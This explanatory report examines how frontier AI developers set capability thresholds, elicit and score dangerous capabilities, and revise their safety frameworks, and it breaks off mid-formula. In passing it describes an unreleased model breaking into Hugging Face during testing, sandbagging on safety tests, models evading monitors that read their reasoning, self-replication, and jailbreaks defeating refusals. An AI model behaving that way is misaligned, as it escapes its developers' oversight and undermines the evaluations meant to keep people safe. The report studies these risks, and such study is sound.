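# Measuring catastrophic risk from highly capable AI models: thresholds, elicitation, forecasts and their limits

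## What developers set out to measure, and why

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available when its developer releases it. Since 2023, companies that build these models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, have tried to measure whether a model could help cause a catastrophe, for instance by guiding an attacker in making a biological weapon or by breaking into critical computer systems. Each of the three publishes a safety framework, a policy that states which safeguards each dangerous capability requires. Test results influence whether a company releases a model, and sometimes whether it continues training one.

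Developers must make decisions about a newly trained model without past AI catastrophes to count, unlike an insurer pricing car accidents, who has millions of past cases, and they cannot wait for a catastrophe to occur. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026), OpenAI took as its ideal the safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument about risk used in other safety-critical industries. The company acknowledged that AI developers will find it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings its own complexity.

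Developers measure what a model can do because evaluators can observe it and reason from there to a harm that has not happened. The reasoning starts with a severe harm and moves through a threat model, a capability threshold, a proxy test, an elicited score and an estimate of risk to a decision. One case that shows how these steps connect is a person with a little training in biology asking a model for help making a known pathogen.

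### From a feared harm to a decision

Developers first have to choose which harms are bad enough to count. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) defines catastrophic risk as any risk that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, or kill or severely harm "many individuals", including existential risk. The second version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), uses the term "severe harm" and replaces the vague "many" with thousands of people killed or gravely injured, while keeping the economic threshold. In the novice's case, the feared harm is an outbreak that kills thousands. Neither document gives a figure for the probability of such harm that OpenAI would accept.

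A threat model describes the path to that harm, starting either from an actor with access to the model or from the model itself. For biological weapons, OpenAI divides the path into five stages: ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. For the novice, the threat model amounts to a claim about where they get stuck today and a claim that a model's help would get them past that point. Either claim may be wrong. If the real obstacle is poor practical skill in the laboratory, improving the written advice they receive will not change much.

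Under its 2025 framework, OpenAI tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, "net new" (out of reach with the tools of 2021) and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. Measurability is an odd criterion, since a danger is no smaller when nobody can test for it. OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a secondary list of research topics in 2025, and one reason it gave was that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting.

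Developers use the threat model to set a capability threshold, the level of ability at which the framework requires stronger safeguards. In the case of a novice, a model crosses OpenAI's "High" threshold if, roughly, it gives people with a basic technical background meaningful help in creating a known biological threat, beyond what the tools of 2021 would have given them. Evaluators count only this extra help, which they call uplift, because textbooks and search engines already help a novice a good deal.

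Evaluators cannot ask volunteers to grow a dangerous pathogen with a model's help, so they use proxy tasks. For example, the model answers questions that domain experts have written about troubleshooting laboratory processes. OpenAI runs automated tests of this kind on every model its framework covers. It sets an indicative threshold in advance, which is a score it will treat as a sign that the model may have reached the capability threshold. Evaluators then use slower and more expensive methods, such as laboratory studies or attempts by human experts to draw out dangerous help, to check whether the automated scores reflect the model's actual capability.

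The score also depends on how much effort testers put into elicitation, which means getting a model to show the most it can do. OpenAI aims to match what a capable attacker could extract, so it tests a version of the model that almost never refuses, at its highest settings and with the best available scaffold (the software that gives a model tools, memory and repeated attempts). The company still treats the result as a lower bound on what the model can do, because others may later find better techniques.

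A low score shows only that the model failed for these testers, with these tools, at this time, so it may understate what the model can do. The test can also overstate what a novice could do with the model's help, because the novice may still fail at the lab work even if the model answers every troubleshooting question correctly. These two errors won't necessarily cancel out.

To estimate risk from a test score, a developer also needs to know how many people would try to cause harm, how many of them would get past the safeguards, how much the model would raise their chance of success, and how much damage one success would do. Tests of the model cannot supply these facts. Multiplying such quantities gives a risk model, but OpenAI's 2025 framework does not require this calculation. Its Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders, considers the level of capability, the threat model,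 the evidence on safeguards and the risk that other companies' models already create, then judges whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Most of the numbers in this process therefore concern the model's test performance.

If the group finds that the model has crossed the novice threshold, it can recommend release with the planned safeguards, ask for more evidence that those safeguards work, or propose other conditions, such as stronger safeguards. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision, which a board committee can review and the full board can reverse. If the automated scores stay below their indicative thresholds, the group may conclude that the model lacks the capability and recommend nothing further. A false negative here is serious because the model is released without the safeguards that a correct result would have required.

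### Capability, propensity and risk

People who argue about dangerous models often conflate capability, propensity and risk. Capability is what a model can do when someone elicits its best performance. Propensity is what it tends to do in ordinary use, such as refusing a request or deceiving its user. Risk is the likelihood and size of real-world harm, given who has access to the model and what obstacles they face.

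Suppose a model could coach the novice through every stage but refuses whenever a question sounds dangerous. It has high capability but a low propensity to help. The risk depends on how easily a determined person can get around the refusals, perhaps with a jailbreak (a prompt that defeats them). OpenAI therefore tests capability on a version that almost never refuses, and later considers refusals as a safeguard whose strength needs separate evidence.

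Propensity matters more directly when the feared harm would come from the model itself. OpenAI's 2025 framework separates safeguards against a malicious user from safeguards against a misaligned model, meaning one that causes severe harm autonomously. For a misaligned model, OpenAI wants evidence of whether it follows vague instructions, whether it shows signs of deception, and whether overseers would catch it. Propensity can also distort measurements of capability, because a model may deliberately do worse on a safety test than it would in real use, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI says it would look for a way of eliciting performance that overcomes sandbagging or, failing that, assume a conservative upper bound on what the model could have scored.

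Risk can change even when a model's capability does not. If a developer publishes a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, anyone can run a copy that the developer can't monitor, and the risk from the novice goes up. Risk can also fall if the developer restricts access to people it has reason to trust.

### The Preparedness team and its promise of measurement

OpenAI created its Preparedness team in October 2023, according to Infobae's *OpenAI elimina el equipo dedicado a analizar los riesgos* (2026). When OpenAI announced the team, it put Aleksander Mądry in charge and listed questions it could not yet answer, including how dangerous frontier systems are when misused and what malicious actors would do with stolen model weights. The team was to "track, evaluate, forecast and protect" against catastrophic risks in four areas: persuasion tailored to individuals, cybersecurity,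 chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats, and autonomous replication. In a separate update for the UK AI Safety Summit, OpenAI called the empirical understanding of catastrophic risk "nascent".

Mądry (2023), in *Statement of Aleksander Mądry, Head of Preparedness, OpenAI*, told a US Senate forum on 6 December that the company wanted to move the discussion of catastrophic risk past hypothetical scenarios "to measurements and data-driven predictions". Twelve days later, OpenAI published the beta version of its Preparedness Framework. Mądry told Axios, in an interview for *OpenAI touts ‘scientific approach’ to measure catastrophic risk*, "We really need to have science." His team then had four members, including him, and he expected it to grow to between 15 and 20.

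The beta opens by admitting that the scientific study of catastrophic risk from AI had "fallen far short of where we need to be". It sorts each area of risk into four levels, low, medium, high and critical, and OpenAI described its estimates of where the top three begin as "speculative". The company nevertheless based firm rules on these uncertain thresholds. It undertook to release only models that scored medium or below once safeguards were in place, and to continue developing only models that scored high or below.

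Forecasting was part of the plan because some safeguards, such as security against the theft of model weights, take a long time to build. OpenAI therefore promised to research how dangerous capabilities grow with scale, and wrote its rules to apply both when a model reached a risk level and when OpenAI forecast that it would. In one of the beta's hypothetical scenarios, the Preparedness team discovers a much better prompting technique and revises its forecast. It now estimates that cybersecurity risk will become critical within six months, once a new model finishes training, and OpenAI halts that model's training until it has adequate safeguards. The scenario assumes that the team can predict a threshold crossing months ahead, but nobody had shown at the time that this was possible.

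OpenAI also looked for dangers outside its four areas. It offered $25,000 in credits for its software to each of the ten best entries in a public contest on catastrophic misuse. Winning ideas included triggering a financial crisis in a strategically important country and interfering with patients' medication doses. According to OpenAI, roughly 70% of entrants stressed that its models could be used to make malicious actors more persuasive. Sixteen months after the beta, OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework, saying that it did not fit the definition of severe harm and that other policies would cover it.

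### The 2023 scorecard

The beta's main instrument was a scorecard that rated each area before and after the safeguards OpenAI would apply to the model. The document contained a template of this scorecard, which listed persuasion and model autonomy (a model's ability to act and gather resources by itself) as medium before safeguards and low afterwards. It listed the remaining areas, including cybersecurity and CBRN threats, as low both before and after.

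OpenAI stated that none of these ratings came from real evaluations, and the template leaves the supporting results blank. Its biology example outlines an experiment to test the novice's case. Undergraduates with some relevant coursework would draft instructions for developing a dangerous agent, some using only a search engine and others using a search engine and a GPT model. The template gives their success rates as "X% vs X%". Other entries leave blank the rate at which a model with an extensive scaffold could buy server space and the extra points a hacking contestant would gain from ChatGPT. The template also gives a low rating to unknown unknowns, which are risks that nobody had yet identified.

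The scorecard specified how OpenAI would rate a model before and after adding safeguards. For the "before" rating, OpenAI would test the model without safeguards, using tailored prompts, and would also test versions fine-tuned (trained further) for the particular misuse. It would repeat these tests during training, including whenever effective compute had more than doubled. Effective compute is a measure of the computing behind a model that also credits better algorithms. For the "after" rating, OpenAI would run the same tests on the model with its safeguards on.

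In 2025 OpenAI dropped the second round of testing, calling the approach "flawed". The novice's case suggests why, since a model that has learned to refuse would score close to zero on troubleshooting questions and be rated low risk, even though anyone with a working jailbreak could still get the answers. The 2025 framework instead calls for separate evidence on each safeguard, such as how much effort expert testers need to break the refusals or how quickly staff catch and ban users who abuse the model. OpenAI also dropped the labels "low" and "medium", which had played no operational role in its work.

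### From voluntary policies to legal duties

Anthropic published such a policy before OpenAI did, releasing its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 with help from the testing group ARC Evals, now METR, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Scaling AI Safely*. Google DeepMind followed in May 2024 with its Frontier Safety Framework, built around what it calls critical capability levels. Anthropic rewrote its policy in 2026.

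These documents were voluntary, and in February 2025 OpenAI (2025) still presented its framework as progress on voluntary commitments from the Bletchley and Seoul AI summits. Some legal requirements have since followed. On 28 May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how its practices align with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The new document allows for the Preparedness Framework to define catastrophic risk differently.

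OpenAI has also changed who measures these risks. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July 2026, which OpenAI denies. Neither side disputes that senior staff in existing teams are now responsible for areas such as biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI says they report to its head of safety.

In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that it had no model at the critical level in any area and expected to update its framework before it had one. It announced a rewrite of the framework on 18 August 2026. Constantin's (2026) *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reports that by then the company had concluded that its forthcoming model Astra might have reached the critical threshold for cybersecurity, and that another unreleased model had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models,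 during testing. OpenAI had not been running its new monitoring on the model that escaped because, by its chief scientist's account, it had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September, confirmed that Astra met the critical threshold.

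## Setting thresholds that a test can decide

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, based on comparing its evidence with a sentence it had written in April 2025. Every capability threshold is a sentence like this. Its writers must turn a threat model into a claim about an AI model that evaluators can find to be true or false. Whether evaluators can do so depends heavily on the wording.

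### Five choices in one sentence

OpenAI set its High threshold for biology out of fear that terrorists will attack more often with agents that are already known. A model meets the threshold if it can give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance", compared with unlimited access to the tools of 2021, that enables them to create a known biological or chemical threat. To define this threshold, OpenAI had to choose an actor, a baseline, a task, an outcome and an amount of help, but it gave a number only for the baseline.

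The actor is a novice, meaning anyone with "a basic relevant technical background". In 2023 OpenAI gave the example of someone who had taken an introductory undergraduate biology course, but it dropped the example in 2025. A student who has taken one term of lectures and a technician who grows cells every day could both count as novices. With a model's help, the technician might complete a task that the student still can't, so a study's result may depend on whom the evaluators recruited.

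OpenAI fixed the baseline at 2021, the year before it released ChatGPT. A fixed baseline shows how small gains add up. If each of five successive models raises a novice's chance of success by three percentage points over the one before, each gain looks small, but the fifth model has added fifteen points over the tools of 2021. However, evaluators can't easily give a control group the internet as it was in 2021.

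OpenAI considers rival models later, when it decides how strong its safeguards must be. If another developer releases an equally capable model with weaker safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own requirements. To do so, it must announce the change, judge that overall risk does not rise meaningfully, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

The task is fairly clear, since OpenAI has in mind expert knowledge and help with laboratory work. The outcome is less clear. OpenAI divides the path to a biological attack into five stages that end in release, but its threshold mentions only creating a threat. It also doesn't list which known threats count, though some are much harder to make than others. OpenAI uses biological tests to represent the whole category, including chemistry, because biological weapons could do more damage. A model that was unusually good at chemistry might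 therefore cross the threshold without any test detecting it.

The threshold does not specify how large a gain must be to count as "meaningful". Suppose 5 in 100 novices succeed with the tools of 2021 and 8 in 100 succeed with the model. That is a gain of three percentage points, which sounds small, or a relative gain of 60%, which sounds large. If the model instead raised the rate from 1 in 1,000 to 5 in 1,000, five times as many novices would succeed, but a study with a few hundred volunteers would probably miss the increase.

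OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework of 2026 has since illustrated the same level of capability with a model whose answers resemble a conversation with a subject expert, would be hard for a non-specialist to find online, and lead to successful troubleshooting. Evaluators can check most of this with question-and-answer tests. But these examples only describe good advice, and the threshold is about what a novice manages to make with it.

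### How the wording changed between 2023 and 2025

OpenAI rewrote its thresholds when it replaced the beta framework. The table paraphrases both versions. A zero-day exploit attacks a flaw that the software's makers do not yet know about.

| Threshold | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Biology, High | An expert can develop a novel threat, or a person with basic training can create a threat | A novice can create a known threat |
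| Biology, Critical | An expert can develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or anyone at all can create a known one, or the model with lab equipment completes the whole process without people | As in 2023, but without the clause about anyone at all |
| Cyber, High | The model develops high-value exploits against hardened targets alone, or carries out a whole operation from a detailed strategy | The model removes bottlenecks to scaling attacks, for instance by automating operations against reasonably hardened targets |
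| Cyber, Critical | The model develops zero-day exploits across all software projects, or plans and executes novel attacks on hardened targets from a high-level goal | The model develops zero-day exploits in many hardened critical systems, or does the same planning and execution |
| AI research, High | The model completes open-ended tasks that are a significant step towards self-improvement | The model is worth as much as a strong mid-career engineer assisting every researcher |
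| AI research, Critical | The model does AI research fully autonomously, for instance by finding a 2x gain in compute efficiency | The model is a superhuman research scientist, or causes a generational improvement in one fifth of the 2024 time, for several months |

OpenAI raised its biology thresholds in two places between 2023 and 2025. A model that let someone with no training create a known threat would have been Critical in 2023 but is only High under the 2025 wording. A model that helped an expert develop a weak novel threat used to be High, because OpenAI regarded weak novel threats as a leading indicator of catastrophic ones, but the 2025 version has no level for such a model. OpenAI did not include either revision in its list of key changes.

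These shifts matter because each level has different consequences. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains that High capability could amplify existing paths to severe harm, so the model needs adequate safeguards before release. Critical capability could open unprecedented paths to severe harm, so safeguards are also required during development. OpenAI had not worked out what those safeguards would be, so it committed to halting further development of a Critical model until it had.

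OpenAI lowered its cybersecurity thresholds between 2023 and 2025. Part of the earlier wording required a model to find exploits "across all software projects". No finite series of tests could show this, and one obscure program that resisted the model would disprove it. A model able to break into most of the world's hospitals and power stations might have stayed below that part of the threshold indefinitely. The newer wording requires exploits in "many hardened real-world critical systems", which evaluators can demonstrate by having the model break into some, although OpenAI does not say how many are required. The High threshold also became easier to reach. The 2023 example of a high-value exploit was taking over an iPhone without its owner touching anything, whereas the 2025 wording asks only for "operationally relevant" vulnerabilities.

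The revised Critical wording mattered sooner than OpenAI may have expected. OpenAI repeated it almost word for word in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), when it announced that it could not rule out that Astra had crossed the Critical threshold.

OpenAI's earlier threshold for AI research was a single achievement, a 2x gain in compute efficiency, which means getting the same result from half the computing. Researchers can check such a gain by training a model the new way, but one discovery does not show that more will follow. In 2025, OpenAI changed the threshold to a sustained pace of progress, in which a generational improvement (such as the step from its o1 model to o3) takes a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024. OpenAI gives four weeks as an example, which implies about 20 weeks in 2024.

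This measure comes late, and OpenAI calls it a lagging indicator. If "several months" means three, the company would have made about 15 months of progress at the 2024 rate before it could confirm the acceleration. It would also have to show that the AI caused the speed-up, since more chips or staff could do the same. OpenAI's leading indicator, a superhuman research scientist, would come earlier, but the framework contains no test for it.

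Under the 2023 beta, a model could also be rated Critical if it could survive and copy itself in the wild, or escape with its own weights despite the security measures then in place. Neither ability appears in the 2025 thresholds. OpenAI made autonomous replication a research topic because it considered the threat model immature, and said it might start tracking the ability later. So a model's ability to support itself financially and copy itself from server to server would have stopped development under the beta, but no longer does so by itself.

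### Which dangers get a threshold

OpenAI writes thresholds only for risks that meet five criteria, which it adapted partly from Meta's safety framework. A risk is plausible only if someone can trace a causal path from the capability to severe harm, and it is severe only if at least one believable path ends in harm above the minimum OpenAI sets in deaths or dollars. An old kind of attack can count as "net new" if AI makes it possible for a new kind of attacker, on a new scale or at a lower cost. The harm must also be immediate, or inevitable because no feasible remedy exists.

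A risk counts as measurable only if there are tests that "closely track the potential for the severe harm". There is a reasonable case for this requirement, since a threshold that nobody can test will never trigger a safeguard, and publishing one might reassure people without good reason. But a developer has less reason to build tests for a risk it has decided not to track, so an unmeasured risk could easily stay unmeasured.

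OpenAI tried to deal with this by creating research categories for dangers that don't meet its criteria for tracking. They cover autonomy over long tasks, sandbagging (deliberately underperforming on tests), autonomous replication, the undermining of safeguards, and nuclear and radiological weapons. The company promises to develop threat models and tests for each, but it sets no thresholds and no deadline for moving any of them to the tracked list. Leaving sandbagging off that list is awkward because it could make the tests for every tracked category unreliable.

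In 2023, OpenAI's High level for persuasion was a model as persuasive as a "country-wide change agent", and its Critical level was a model that could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their natural interest. OpenAI removed both levels in April 2025 and did not make persuasion a research category. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported the decision for Fortune in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, under a headline saying that the company no longer saw mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk.

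OpenAI argued that many of these problems need society-wide solutions, and said it would rely on its rules against political manipulation and its investigations of misuse. It did not say which of the five criteria persuasion fails. Persuasion probably meets the measurability criterion, because researchers can compare a model's arguments with human ones. It seems more likely to fail on severity, because the harm from a stolen election is not directly measured in deaths or dollars, or on speed, because propaganda usually works slowly enough for others to answer it.

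This explanation works better for ordinary propaganda than for the extreme case. In 2023 OpenAI described a model at the Critical level as a powerful weapon for controlling nation-states and extracting secrets, and such a weapon seems capable of causing severe harm. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, agreed that persuasion often calls for a response from society but denied that this excused OpenAI. He also cited an evaluation of the argument by OpenAI's o3 model, which recommended restoring persuasion at least as a research category. That seems right, because OpenAI created its research categories for dangers that do not meet its criteria.

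Google DeepMind did the opposite five months later. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) announced a threshold for models that could systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings. The current *Frontier Safety Framework* (Google DeepMind, 2026) still marks this threshold as exploratory. DeepMind agrees that manipulation causes harm relatively slowly and that society can defend itself. It keeps the threshold but treats these points as a reason to avoid costlier security for such a model.

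### The description and the score

Evaluators cannot observe "meaningful assistance" directly, so OpenAI pairs each capability threshold, which is described in words, with indicative thresholds on its automated tests. OpenAI wants these tests to have high precision (the share of alarms that are correct) and high recall (the share of dangerous models that set off an alarm).

The choice of threshold score trades precision against recall. Suppose a developer tests 20 models, five of which could coach a novice. With the indicative threshold at 70 points, the test flags four models, three of them correctly. Precision is 75%, but recall is 60% because the test misses two dangerous models. If the developer lowers the threshold to 50 points, the test flags nine models, including all five dangerous ones. Recall rises to 100%, but precision falls to 56%. Most people would accept four false alarms to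 avoid releasing two dangerous models without safeguards, although each false alarm takes up the developer's time and money.

Real evaluators cannot do this calculation because nobody knows which models were truly dangerous. A low score is usually easier to interpret than a high one, since a model that cannot answer basic troubleshooting questions is unlikely to guide anyone through the whole process. OpenAI acknowledges in its Frontier Governance Framework that some tests can help rule out a capability but that passing them does not establish that a model has it.

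Scoring above or below the indicative threshold doesn't determine whether a model has crossed the capability threshold. Even when a model scores above the indicative threshold, the Safety Advisory Group can ask for more evidence before declaring the capability threshold crossed. The framework describes this decision as a holistic judgement and doesn't give any of the indicative scores.

Google DeepMind has a similar arrangement but also allows for progress between tests. It calls its capability thresholds "critical capability levels" and tests for them with "early warning evaluations". It sets an alert threshold meant to be triggered if a model might reach the critical level before the next full assessment. If scores on a test were rising by about 10 points between assessments, and a score of 80 seemed to correspond to the critical level, the alert threshold would have to be 70 or lower.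 Google DeepMind says it may test more often, or adjust the alert threshold, if progress speeds up.

Google DeepMind may move an alert threshold after a model has reached it, if it judges that the model is still far from the critical level and that the risk remains acceptable. This is sensible when a test turns out to be too easy. But a company that wanted to avoid responding to an alert could do the same, and readers of the framework can't tell which has happened because it doesn't include the alert thresholds. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review of the April 2026 update, says the framework has improved but objects that it still relies on internal judgement with limited outside accountability.

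One improvement was a set of lower thresholds, which DeepMind calls tracked capability levels, for harm that is significant but not severe. The company already had a critical level for CBRN weapons, which a model reaches if it gives actors with low to medium resources enough uplift to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. Because this definition includes the harm itself, an evaluator needs to estimate how many attackers there are and what they would do, as well as what the model can do. OpenAI's wording covers only what a novice could create, which is closer to something a test can show but further from the resulting harm.

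### Three ways to describe automated research

The companies also differ over AI that speeds up AI research. The testing group METR counted twelve developers with published policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, including Anthropic with version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Before its 2026 rewrite, Anthropic's policy had two thresholds for this risk. A model reached the lower one if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. It reached the higher one if it could dramatically accelerate progress, which Anthropic explained as making two years of average progress in one.

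A model reaches one of Google DeepMind's thresholds when it can fully automate the work of any Google team improving AI capabilities, at roughly the same total cost. It reaches another when people have used it to accelerate AI development "substantially" beyond historical rates.

A job is a convenient measure because everyone at a company has a fair idea of what its junior researchers do. The word "fully" is a problem, though, because a model that did 95% of a junior researcher's work would fall short of Anthropic's lower threshold even if it had already made the laboratory much faster. DeepMind's threshold is even harder to reach because of its condition about cost, under which a model that replaced a team at ten times the price would not count.

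A measure of pace avoids that problem, but the companies set very different thresholds. OpenAI's Critical level requires a fivefold speed-up and Anthropic's higher threshold a twofold one, while DeepMind gives no figure. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because OpenAI counts generations of models and Anthropic counted effective compute. Still, a laboratory moving at three times its old speed could have crossed Anthropic's threshold and remained well short of OpenAI's.

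For these thresholds, Google DeepMind lets itself use records of its own progress as well as formal tests. With weapons, it worries that outsiders might put more effort into eliciting a model's abilities than its evaluators did, but it does not expect anyone outside to try harder than Google to speed up AI research.

### Risk tiers in Europe

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires developers who sign it to set thresholds as measurable tiers of risk, defined by what a model can do. At least one tier must lie above the model's current level, so that the developer has decided in advance what would count as worse. Developers must also leave a safety margin for errors in their tests and weaknesses in their safeguards.

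OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework is partly its public response to these requirements. It sets out three tiers each for cyber offence, CBRN weapons and loss of control. Loss of control here means that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The top two tiers for cyber offence and for biology repeat the High and Critical thresholds of the Preparedness Framework almost word for word. The tiers for loss of control are new, and OpenAI calls them exploratory, except for self-improvement. A model reaches the middle tier for loss of control if it is broadly equal to a human expert on complex, sustained tasks and can reliably evade detection, even by monitors that read its written reasoning.

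In this document, OpenAI covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or to at least $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. That is a much lower bar than in the Preparedness Framework, which covers thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Yet the biological threshold is worded the same way in both. If OpenAI had worked out how much help a novice would need to cause each amount of harm, the two thresholds would probably differ. The company seems to have chosen the description first and attached it to each definition of harm afterwards.

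Persuasion returned in the same document under the name of harmful manipulation, but without any levels. OpenAI says it is still in the early stages of working out how to assess the risk, and that monitoring after release may address many of these problems better than testing beforehand. As an example of a safety margin, it says it has sometimes treated a model as over a threshold, even without direct evidence, because it could not rule this out. A margin in points on a test would be easier for an outsider to check, but it would help only if the score tracked the danger closely.

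### Too high, or too vague to settle

Some critics think OpenAI's thresholds are in the wrong place. In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, thezvi welcomed the 2023 document but thought that its Critical thresholds and its High threshold for autonomy seemed too high. He thought a mistake in the Critical thresholds could be fatal. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, another commentator was "moderately worried" about the thresholds in the 2025 revision, especially those for cybersecurity.

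Where OpenAI sets its Critical threshold matters because its strictest rules for development start there. A model just below the threshold can spend months inside the company under looser rules. For example, a model broke into Hugging Face during testing in July 2026. OpenAI says this did not involve Astra, which later became the first model it designated as Critical, so the model that broke in had not been placed at the level where safeguards during development become mandatory.

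OpenAI could fairly reply that the break-in caused far less than hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, and that it never designed the Critical threshold to catch incidents of this size. But it did change its rules. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced new monitoring for all reinforcement-learning runs and evaluations with tools that involve models "of Sol capability or higher". Sol is GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had rated High. Whether a model is at least as capable as Sol is easier to settle than a question about many hardened systems, though the answer still depends on the tests used to compare the two models. By November, every model also had to pass a safety review before moving to the next stage of development, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

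The complaint about vagueness is harder to answer. The decision often rests on words such as "meaningful", "many", "reasonably hardened" and "substantially", so two honest evaluators could disagree about the same results. A company that wants to release a model can also decide what "meaningful" means after seeing the scores. In 2023 thezvi warned that the framework relied on OpenAI to honour its spirit and not game the metrics.

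One defence of thresholds without precise numbers is that such numbers would have been more precise than the evidence supported. OpenAI came close to this argument in 2023, when it called its thresholds speculative and said it expected research to refine them. Google DeepMind also warns that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis" because the science is still developing. If a framework set the limit at ten percentage points of uplift, nobody could show that nine points were safe, but developers might still come to treat nine as permission to proceed.

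OpenAI's later proposal shows that a precise measure can fail to capture the relevant risk. On 30 November 2026 the company called for developers to share capability thresholds and to prove that their safeguards were adequate before crossing each one, according to РБК-Україна's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати* (2026). To measure progress it suggested perplexity, which captures how well a model predicts text, as the closest thing to an IQ score for models, perhaps combined with other tests. Perplexity can be calculated to several decimal places, but it doesn't measure whether a model could help a novice make a pathogen. OpenAI conceded that a measure of intelligence does not guarantee control, and it wanted developers to show first that they could monitor a system's behaviour well enough.

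When nobody knows where the danger begins, avoiding false precision is a good reason to keep numbers out of the capability threshold, but it doesn't justify withholding the indicative scores. An indicative score is only a reason to look more closely, so a developer can publish one without pretending to know more than it does, and can revise it publicly as it learns more. OpenAI named provisional figures in 2023, when it knew less. Its Medium level for cybersecurity gave the example of a model that more than halved the time an attacker needed for key tasks. OpenAI removed that figure in 2025 along with the Medium level.

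Vague wording in a threshold causes the most trouble when a model is close to it. The chatbots of 2023 were so far away that nobody needed a definition of "many" to see that they could not break into hardened critical systems by themselves. When a model is close, a developer would have much less room to choose the convenient answer if it had published its cutoff scores and its interpretation of words like "many" before testing.

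## Building the tests and reading their scores

After writing a capability threshold, a developer has to choose a test for it. Marking a model's answers to a few hundred exam questions costs little, and the developer can repeat it for every release. Paying specialists to spend weeks trying to get dangerous help from the model costs far more but is closer to what an attacker would do.

### From exam questions to simulated attacks

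Tests of biological capability usually start with questions written by experts. One widely used set is the Virology Capabilities Test, which the biosecurity organisation SecureBio built to measure how well a model can troubleshoot laboratory work. It has 279 questions, 172 of which require the model to interpret images, and it excludes explicitly hazardous material. The developers of a model called Beam used only the 107 questions that don't require interpreting images, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) puts human experts' score on these at 21.1%. Without this baseline, a model's score of, say, 40% would look poor.

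Scores also depend on the answer format. SecureBio recommends asking models to select every correct option, but OpenAI asked its o3 model to choose only one. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) showed how much this could matter. In OpenAI's format, o3 and the earlier o1 both scored 59%, so the newer model seemed no better at virology. When SecureBio tested them in its own format, o1 scored 35% and o3 scored 44%. OpenAI had also used an early version of the test with slightly different questions, but the format probably explains most of the drop. With five options, random guessing gives the right answer 20% of the time if only one is correct, but only 1 time in 31 if any number may be correct.

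A model that answers questions well may still be unable to complete a task, so evaluators also give models tools and a goal. OpenAI, for example, tests whether a model can order the starting materials for a biological weapon over the internet. In cybersecurity, the usual exercise is a capture-the-flag task, in which a model must exploit a weakness in a computer system to retrieve a hidden "flag". The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, sorts these tasks by difficulty. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, solved expert-level tasks 73% of the time. No model had solved any of them before April 2025.

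Each of these tasks tests one skill, while a real intruder has to link dozens of steps across many machines. AISI therefore built a simulated corporate network called "The Last Ones", which has four subnets and about 20 hosts, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. The attack has 32 steps, from reconnaissance to full control of the network, and AISI estimates it would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 runs, and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

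In expert red-teaming, specialists question the model freely and adapt their approach to its responses. They can notice a danger that nobody thought to write a question about. But their findings are harder to compare, because two teams may try different things and neither produces a score that others could reproduce exactly.

### Quick tests and deep dives

OpenAI calls its slower checks, such as red-teaming and laboratory studies, "deep dives". It says it separated them from the automated tests because advances in reasoning let it improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run. OpenAI can't complete a laboratory study that takes months before every release on that schedule.

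Automated tests can miss anything their writers did not anticipate. A model might be poor at troubleshooting a standard procedure but very good at suggesting an easier one, and a fixed set of questions about the standard procedure would not reveal that. Deep dives by experts can catch this, but they involve few people and take long enough that the developer may be working with a stronger version of the model by the time they finish.

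The order of OpenAI's tests creates a further problem, because the Safety Advisory Group may stop if the automated scores are low. A deep dive on each flagged model will identify false alarms, but it can't catch a dangerous model that the automated tests missed. OpenAI also plans periodic deep dives to validate the automated tests, which would help if some of them examined models with low scores. For Astra, OpenAI relied on both expert assessments and internal evaluations when it concluded that it could not rule out Critical capability.

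### What ten runs can show

AISI later tested a newer checkpoint (saved version) of Mythos Preview. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this checkpoint finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 runs, double the earlier success rate of 30%. But ten runs is a small sample, and the success rate will vary from one set of ten to another even if the model's ability stays the same.

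Let p be the model's true success rate, the share of runs it would finish if AISI could repeat the test forever. If the runs are independent, the probability of exactly k successes in n runs is

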